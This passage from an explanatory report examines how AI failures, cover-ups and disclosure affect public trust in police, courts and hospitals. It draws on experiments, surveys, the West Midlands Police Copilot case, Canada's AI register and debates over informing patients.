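With the main experiment's first 240 participants, the difference in outrage could have been due to chance, so the researchers recruited several hundred more. Adding people after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, but they announced the change beforehand and found the same pattern in five other samples. The effect was smaller, at 0.26, in the largest of these, which had 1,503 people in Britain, and that figure is probably closer to the truth.

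One of the same researchers has since reported contrary evidence. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), describes four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had discriminated in the same way. This conflicts with the proposed explanation for the lower outrage, that people see algorithms as less motivated by prejudice. That explanation is therefore in doubt, even if the outrage result holds.

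Bigman and colleagues' findings are consistent with the spillover experiments, because outrage at one tool is different from expectations about others. Someone can be only mildly angry at a biased risk tool, since it has no intent to harm, and still expect the tool in the next county to be biased. That combination would be bad for the people affected, because it would lower trust in the courts that use such tools without producing much of the public pressure that gets the tools fixed. However, all the hiring experiments concerned private companies, and nobody knows whether people would be as forgiving of a court.

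### Fair treatment by police and judges

People judge police and courts partly by how officers and judges reach decisions. The psychologist Tom Tyler made the classic case for this in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), using interviews with Chicago residents. Those who thought an officer or judge had treated them fairly were more likely to regard the law as legitimate, and perceived fairness affected this view more than whether the decision had gone their way. Fair treatment, or procedural justice, includes a chance to give one's side, a neutral decision-maker, respect, and a sense that the authority means well.

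Eric Loomis could tell the court about his life, but he had less chance to give his side because he could not question a risk score whose formula nobody in the room knew. Some defendants, however, might think a score more neutral than a judge who seems to dislike them.

Field experiments on procedural justice have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues had police follow a script at half of 60 roadside breath-test operations. Officers using the script explained the checks and invited questions, and drivers who heard it thought better of the police. Researchers in Scotland tried something similar but did not find this benefit, and drivers in the scripted group were if anything less satisfied. Procedural justice may matter a great deal even if a script is a poor way to provide it.

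In *Artificial fairness?* (2021), an online experiment by Zoë Hobson and colleagues, people considered a police decision less fair and less appropriate when an algorithm made it than when an officer did. However, those who read about a successful use of an algorithm became more supportive of police using algorithms in general. One algorithm's success may therefore raise support for others, just as a failure may lower it, though successes are less likely to reach the news.

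Public approval also depends on which agency uses the tool. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) asked 4,200 people about police uses of AI. Respondents preferred a local sheriff to use it rather than the Federal Bureau of Investigation, but whether the agency had the staff and expertise to use it well did not affect their views. Public approval is therefore not a good guide to which agencies are competent, which is worrying because a lack of expertise let OxRec's errors last.

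In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in two experiments that people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than the same proceedings before a human one. The gap had less to do with the chance to be heard than with doubts about whether the AI would be accurate and consider the case thoroughly. It narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing. However, the experiments concerned an AI that replaces the judge, while COMPAS only advises one, and a defendant may feel quite differently about a human judge who has read a score.

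### Whether a cover-up costs more than the failure

Research on other kinds of wrongdoing suggests that hiding a failure makes things worse if the truth comes out. Lawyers use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can. In 1993 Kipling Williams and colleagues tested this with mock juries and found that damaging facts hurt the client less if the client's own lawyer mentioned them first.

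Peter Kim and colleagues compared apologies with denials in 2004. Their participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. When the accusation was of incompetence, an apology restored more trust than a denial. When it was of dishonesty, a denial worked better, presumably because people think honest people can make mistakes but don't cheat. When evidence of guilt appeared later, accountants who had apologised kept more trust than those who had denied the accusation.

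Concealing a fault can damage trust in an institution more than the fault itself. A fault in a scan reader suggests that a hospital was careless. If managers knew about the fault and denied it, patients also have to wonder what else the managers are hiding, and better software will not remove that doubt. Cruise lost its California permits partly because regulators said it had misrepresented what its car did, and the Post Office's long defence of Horizon did much to turn a software fault into a national scandal.

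None of these experiments involved AI, and neither real case shows how much confidence was lost because of the concealment rather than the harm. To separate the two, a researcher would need to describe the same AI failure to several groups and vary only whether the institution admitted it, stayed silent or denied it.

An institution may have reason to hide a fault even if being caught would badly damage public confidence in it. Suppose that admitting a fault would lower confidence in a hospital by 10 points, and being caught hiding it would lower confidence by 25. If the chance of being caught is 30%, the expected loss from hiding the fault is 7.5 points. Admitting it is better for the hospital's reputation only if that chance exceeds 40%. Opacity weakens the incentive to admit faults because outsiders who cannot examine a system are unlikely to discover them. Merely disclosing that AI was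 involved can also reduce confidence, which makes silence more tempting.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

A British case combined several of these mechanisms. On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli team, in Birmingham. The city's Safety Advisory Group had barred the visiting fans after West Midlands Police advised that the match was high-risk. The force's intelligence report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place.

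MPs on the home affairs committee asked how this had happened. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told them that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", according to a *Guardian* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Fox, a lecturer in police studies, notes that he twice denied using AI. In January 2026 Guildford wrote to the committee that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He said that he had learned this only the previous Friday, had honestly believed his earlier account, and had not meant to mislead anyone (Firstpost). The admission came weeks after the denials (Computing, *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision*).

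The consequences followed quickly:

- Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, called on Guildford to resign and wanted inspectors to put the force under special measures (PC Gamer).
- The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and announced that she would seek new powers to dismiss chief constables.
- Guildford retired. Wood (2026), in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*, reports that he received almost £60,000 on leaving.
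- The force apologised and suspended its use of the AI tool, according to OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026).

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, said it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. The fact that they are under investigation does not mean that any of them has been found to have committed misconduct.

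The AI's false information was only part of what went wrong. The police inspectorate's preliminary review blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes (Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*), though the OECD's AI-generated summary treats the false information as the cause of the ban. The force had also told MPs that Jewish representatives supported the ban, and later withdrew the claim because its records contained no such support. No one has reported that AI played a part in that error. An officer who wanted evidence for a ban could have accepted a false story from a person just as readily.

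A list of fixtures would have shown that there was no such match, so finding the fault did not require understanding a language model. The source of the error stayed hidden for longer, and apparently the chief constable did not know it either. If his account is true, he was not covering anything up, but he gave Parliament a confident answer about how his staff worked without having found out. Until someone investigates, the public cannot tell an honest wrong denial from a lie, and it can damage trust as much. An institution that does not record where its staff use AI therefore risks its reputation each time it is asked about that use.

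The case cannot show how much public confidence the force lost, or how much of any loss was due to AI. The resignation demands and the home secretary's statement show the views of officials rather than those of people in Birmingham, and public anger about the ban had started well before anyone mentioned Copilot.

### What surveys ask about

Surveys on AI mostly measure trust in how institutions use AI, rather than confidence in the institutions themselves. Malcom reports in *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm* that, in a nationally representative American survey, 65.8% of adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. People who trusted the health system more in general also trusted it more with AI. AI failures might be lowering trust in hospitals, but it is at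 least as likely that people who already distrust hospitals also distrust the AI that hospitals buy.

Survey answers about medical AI depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 poll by the Pew Research Center, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosing disease and recommending treatments. Two surveys presented in December 2025 found most people reluctant to let ChatGPT and similar tools diagnose them, but hopeful about technology that uses AI to help diagnose cancer (ecancer). The wordings suggest different decision-makers, the AI for "relied on" and a doctor for "help". The experiments on hospital blame also found that people care which of the two decides.

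Americans were similarly ambivalent about police AI. In a 2021 Pew survey, 46% said widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% said it would be bad, and 27% were unsure.

The pollster Gallup regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in institutions. KFF, a health policy organisation, asks whether they trust health agencies to make the right recommendations, and the motoring organisation AAA asks whether they would trust a fully self-driving car or be afraid to ride in one. The table gives some results.

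| Object of trust | Result | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Medical system (Gallup) | 32% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in 2025 | 36% in 2019, 51% in 2020 |
| Police (Gallup) | 45% in 2025, same question | 43% in 2023, 51% in 2024 |
| Criminal justice system (Gallup) | 17% in 2025, same question | 24% in 2020, 14% in 2022 |
| Judicial system and courts (Gallup) | 35% had confidence in 2024 | 59% in 2020 |
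| Food and Drug Administration (KFF) | 53% trusted its health recommendations in January 2025 | 65% in June 2023 |
| Self-driving cars (AAA) | 61% afraid and 13% trusting in 2025 | 68% afraid in 2023, 66% in 2024 |

Only the last row is about AI. Confidence in the medical system jumped at the start of the pandemic, and its fall since 2020 has mostly returned it to roughly its earlier level. Confidence in the police rose by eight points in a year when police forces were adopting more AI. Politics, crime and the pandemic affect these figures far more than any risk score or scan-reading tool could, and most people have never heard of the tools whose faults are best documented.

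### Before and after a failure

Measuring how an AI failure changes confidence in an institution requires surveying people before and after the failure, and nobody appears to have published such a study for a hospital, police force or court. The closest evidence is about attitudes to the technology. In late 2017, 63% of American drivers told AAA that they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. That figure rose to 73% in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and was still 71% in January 2019.

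This apparent lasting effect may not be due to the crash, because fear had fallen by 15 points in the year before it, from 78% in early 2017, for no obvious reason. A driver also died in a Tesla on Autopilot a few days after Herzberg was killed, and AAA could not separate the effects of the two events. Later changes do not closely follow the failures. Fear rose from 55% to 68% between early 2022 and early 2023, before a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and was slightly lower the year after.

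A better study would compare the institution with similar ones that had no failure. Suppose confidence in one police force fell from 60% to 52% after a scandal over AI, while confidence in neighbouring forces fell from 60% to 57%. The scandal would then account for about five points of the eight-point fall. With 500 people in each survey, the margin of error would be about six points for the change in one force and about nine points for the comparison between two forces. To measure a five-point effect reliably, researchers would need several thousand interviews per survey, and they would have to carry out half of the surveys before anyone knew there would be a scandal.

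## Whether disclosure and explanation restore trust

Institutions that want to keep or regain public trust are often told to be more transparent. Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, told a health industry event that research shows accountability and transparency drive trust, according to Axios' *Trust presents the biggest challenge in health care AI, industry leaders say* (2026). Experiments only partly support this. People usually trust someone less after learning that person used AI, but explaining a particular decision sometimes increases trust in it.

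### The penalty for admitting to AI use

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested what happens when people disclose that AI helped with their work. According to the business news site Verdict, they ran 13 experiments with over 5,000 people, on tasks that ranged from writing to data analysis to art. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

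Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The reduction was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

Schilke and Reimann argue in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that disclosing AI use makes people doubt how the person works, so fear of AI's mistakes may not be the main reason trust falls. The work seems less typical of the job, the person seems less committed to it, and the result seems less like their own judgement. People raised these concerns in written interviews, and two further experiments were consistent with this explanation. If it is right, proof that scan-reading software is accurate would restore only some of the lost trust, because a patient can believe the software works and still think the doctor is making less effort. The loss of trust might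 also shrink as AI becomes a normal part of the job, but Schilke and Reimann write in a University of Arizona article that this is still unclear.

The penalty for disclosing AI use is smaller for doctors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One group saw a version that did not mention AI, and three others saw versions saying that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5. The figures in brackets are differences from the first group in standard deviations.

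| Stated use of AI | Trustworthiness | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.66 (0.26) | 3.32 (0.28) |
| Diagnosis | 3.62 (0.30) | 3.16 (0.40) |
| Treatment | 3.61 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.41) |

Trust was only 6 or 7% lower than for the first doctor. But a doctor who used AI for paperwork lost nearly as much trust as one who used it to choose treatments, so fear of a wrong diagnosis doesn't easily explain the loss.

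*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 1,030 people, compared doctors who used AI for diagnosis and treatment with doctors who said they never did. Participants thought the AI users were less warm and less competent, and were less willing to follow their treatment plans. The gap in willingness to book an appointment was about 0.56 standard deviations, converted from the published statistics. That is larger than in the first study, perhaps because a promise never to use AI attracts people who dislike it. Few hospitals could honestly make that promise, so the first study is the better guide for a hospital deciding whether to disclose its use of AI. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the follow-up found a larger penalty among people under 45, which gives little support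 to the idea that the penalty will fade as a generation familiar with AI grows older.

*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports that patients in focus groups about AI in heart care, by contrast, generally expected their opinion of their doctor to stay the same. Many took AI use as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. These patients may have been wrong about how they would react, but they were also thinking of doctors they knew, some for many years, while participants who saw the advertisements were judging strangers they knew almost nothing else about.

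### Explaining a decision

Telling people that AI was involved gives them a reason for doubt but no way to resolve it, which an explanation might provide. In 2023 Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University published two experiments that separated the effect of letting outsiders inspect an algorithm from the effect of explaining its decision. Participants read about an official who used an algorithm to refuse a visa or to flag someone for suspected welfare fraud. Explanations had a stronger effect on trust than access did, and some of the benefit extended to trust in the official. The effects were not consistent across the two cases, so a result from visas may not apply to bail.

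How much to explain is a separate problem. René Kizilcec, then at Stanford University, studied it in 2016 with 103 students on an online course who had marked one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for harsh and lenient markers. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and the rest got that explanation plus their original marks and the details of the calculation.

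Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less, unless they had read the short account. Also showing students the marks and the calculation lowered trust again, perhaps because they could then see how much their markers had disagreed. The sample was small, and only some of the students were disappointed. Still, they are the relevant group for courts and insurers, which mostly have to explain their decisions to disappointed people.

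*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, also found that trust fell when an article carried a detailed note about how AI had helped to write it, but not when the note was one line long. About two-thirds of the readers still preferred the detailed note. Both kinds of note led readers to check the article's sources more often, and the detailed one did so more. A publisher that looked only at trust ratings would miss this effect.

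### When more trust is the wrong aim

An explanation that raises trust can do harm if the system is faulty. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, and an explanation raises the share of cases in which the doctor follows the software from 60% to 80%. If the software is right 90% of the time, and the doctor does not follow it more often when it is right, the doctor's accuracy goes from

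0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%

to

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%.

If a fault makes the software right only half the time, the same explanation lowers the doctor's accuracy from 60% to 55%. A survey would show the same increase in the doctor's trust in both cases.

An explanation can also mislead without any obvious lie. In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated explanations that matched nearly all of its decisions without mentioning either. Law students who knew about bail were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations than after seeing ones that revealed the use of race and gender. Rudin had warned that a post hoc explanation could make a model appear to use race when it did not. In this experiment the explanations hid the model's actual use of race, and a company selling a biased tool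 would have a motive to hide it deliberately.

*Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025) cites a study in which people trusted an AI more after a mistake if they received a plausible reason for it. But the reason may be false, and even if it is true, it may show that the mistake will happen again.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that institutions should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. Trust is well placed when people give it to the trustworthy and withhold it from everyone else, since it is a mistake either to trust someone dishonest or incompetent or to distrust someone honest and competent. For O'Neill, being trustworthy means being honest, competent and reliable at a particular task. Institutions can work on these qualities directly. They cannot decide whether people trust them, but they can provide evidence that lets people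 judge.

O'Neill doubts that transparency provides that evidence. She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that publishing masses of material can make it harder for people to tell what is true. Evidence is useful only if people can understand and check it. An institution can also help by giving others some power over it, as a shop does when it promises refunds. A hospital could publish how many cancers its AI scan reader missed, or offer a second reading by a radiologist to any patient who asks. A notice saying that the hospital uses AI responsibly would give patients nothing to check.

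Most patients could not judge a published miss rate, since they would need to know which cases the hospital counted and what rate radiologists achieve. They would have to rely on regulators, journalists or their own doctor to interpret it, and then decide whether those people are trustworthy. O'Neill's argument does not remove this difficulty, but it does imply that a fall in trust in the disclosure experiments is bad only if the doctor deserved the higher rating. The advertisements in Reis and colleagues' experiments contained no evidence about whether AI made the doctor better or worse, so participants had no good reason to trust the doctor more or less.

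### Canada's register of government AI

Public registers are the most ambitious attempt to make government AI visible. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. An entry lists the system's name, purpose, users, developer, stage of development, data sources and results, and whether it draws on the government's banks of personal information. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, for tasks such as translating and summarising documents. Microsoft is the most common outside supplier, with 46 systems.

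The register leaves out much of what an affected person would need to know. Entries rarely describe how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise when it is wrong, and many do not mention uncertainty. Nearly a quarter do not specify what data the system uses. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which helps to flag high-risk travellers, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. Yet its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a traveller who keeps getting stopped cannot tell whether officers must act on a flag or only consider it.

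Whole systems may also be missing from the register. It includes only 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. Chinook, a tool immigration officials use to process visa applications, has drawn public criticism but is not listed under that name. Das and colleagues also cite a count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment, though some of the others may not have needed one.

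They expect such a register to support trust at first because it looks like accountability. Over time it could erode trust, as people affected by a decision find that they cannot learn from the entry who made it, on what grounds, or how to object. The register would then have shifted scrutiny onto the public without giving them the means to do it.

This is a prediction, since the researchers studied the register's entries and did not survey Canadians, most of whom may never look at it. An incomplete register is also more useful than none, because critics can point to what is missing, as Das and colleagues did with Chinook. But a register is a weak way to find faults. The Dutch register has an entry for OxRec, the probation tool with the swapped formulas, and no reader could have discovered the swap from it. An entry would be more informative if it also gave the latest accuracy test results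 and the address for appeals.

### Whether hospitals should tell patients

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them about using AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). The share who wanted to be told was 81% if AI analysed their scans and 56% if it scheduled their appointments.

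Only 16% of respondents said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares this with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practices. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 81% includes 9% who did not know which uses their practice had adopted, and a doctor who uses AI for one task does not use it on every patient.

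The American College of Physicians advises doctors to disclose AI when it is involved in a patient's care (epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026)). *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that patients should know when an AI system materially shapes a diagnosis. American courts that follow a 1972 case, *Canterbury v. Spence*, expect doctors to reveal whatever a reasonable patient would consider important in accepting or refusing care. Courts already treat the identity of the person exercising judgement as important, for example when another surgeon takes over an operation or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. The note applies the same reasoning to AI that shapes a diagnosis, because it also exercises judgement. The proposed rule would not require doctors to explain the software or to offer care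 without it.

The trust penalty gives this argument some support, because people who learned that a doctor used AI were less willing to book an appointment. An opponent could reply that people also rated doctors lower for using AI in administration, and that a reaction alone does not show that a fact is relevant to anyone's medical risk.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley, who defends post hoc explanations, rejects a general duty to tell patients when AI is used in their care. AITEC Podcast's *When Your Doctor Uses AI—Should They Tell You?* introduces his critique of four common arguments for such a duty, which appeal to risk, patients' rights, the importance of the information and patients' autonomy. He also warns that disclosure could harm patients by giving hospitals and developers a way to avoid responsibility. After a wrong diagnosis, for example, a hospital could point to the form on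 which the patient had accepted the use of AI. Das and colleagues have a similar worry about registers, but they want better disclosure.

Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* disputes the argument that patients consent implicitly once AI becomes standard practice. It says AI became standard partly because hospitals adopted it without asking patients, so standard use cannot show that they agreed.

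Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford University take a middle position. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) introduces their framework, which starts from the fact that doctors do not usually discuss automatic heart-trace readers with patients, although these affect treatment. What patients should be told about AI depends on how much harm an error could do and whether they could act on the information. By that test, a hospital need not announce its scheduling software, but it should tell patients about an AI recommendation for surgery that they could decline. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke also favours "proportionate transparency".

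The second condition is hard to apply in hospitals because patients often have no choice to make. In the June survey, Yam and colleagues found that 53% of adults thought they had little or no say over whether providers used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. If a hospital runs the same software on every scan, a patient who objects can only go elsewhere. That weakens the case for disclosure under Mello's framework, but it could equally be a reason to offer patients an alternative.

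Some hospitals already tell patients when they use AI. UC San Diego Health uses it to draft replies to patients' messages, and adds a note saying that part of the message was generated automatically and that a named doctor reviewed and edited it. Members of its AI committee wondered whether the note would worry patients, since doctors use other shortcuts without mentioning them, but decided that it was necessary (Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*). Disclosure may reduce patients' satisfaction only slightly. In a 2025 survey experiment at Duke University, Joanna Cavalier and colleagues showed sample replies to about 1,400 members of a patient panel. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and more than three-quarters were satisfied whatever they were told.

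### The incentive to stay silent

A doctor who doesn't disclose using AI avoids the loss of trust that disclosure causes, unless someone finds out. Schilke and Reimann compared people who disclosed their AI use with people whom a third party exposed, and found that exposure reduced trust more. They present this as a dilemma, since both disclosure and silence carry a risk.

Even given this result, whether honesty is the better policy for someone who cares only about reputation depends on the chance of being found out, as it does with a hidden fault. That chance is probably low for a single doctor, since nearly half of patients do not know whether AI has played any part in their care.

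Hospitals treat thousands of patients, so one leaked document can expose all their undisclosed uses of AI at once. A hospital that hid its use of AI might also find it harder to defend the software after a patient is injured, even if the software was not to blame.

There is little direct evidence on how much trust hospitals lose when they don't disclose their use of AI. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for a study of AI in facial surgery, cites experiments in which patients reacted badly to undisclosed AI. Schilke and Reimann's comparison comes from short scenarios, many of them about offices and classrooms. There seems to be no before-and-after survey at a real hospital. Cases such as West Midlands Police don't isolate the effect of non-disclosure, because they also involve a false statement and a harmful decision.

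Requiring every hospital to disclose its use of AI would weaken the incentive to stay silent. In the experiments, disclosure lowered trust even when it was compulsory, but the comparison was between someone who disclosed and someone who did not. If all doctors had to disclose, patients could no longer favour the ones who kept quiet, and might pay more attention to how well each doctor used the software.
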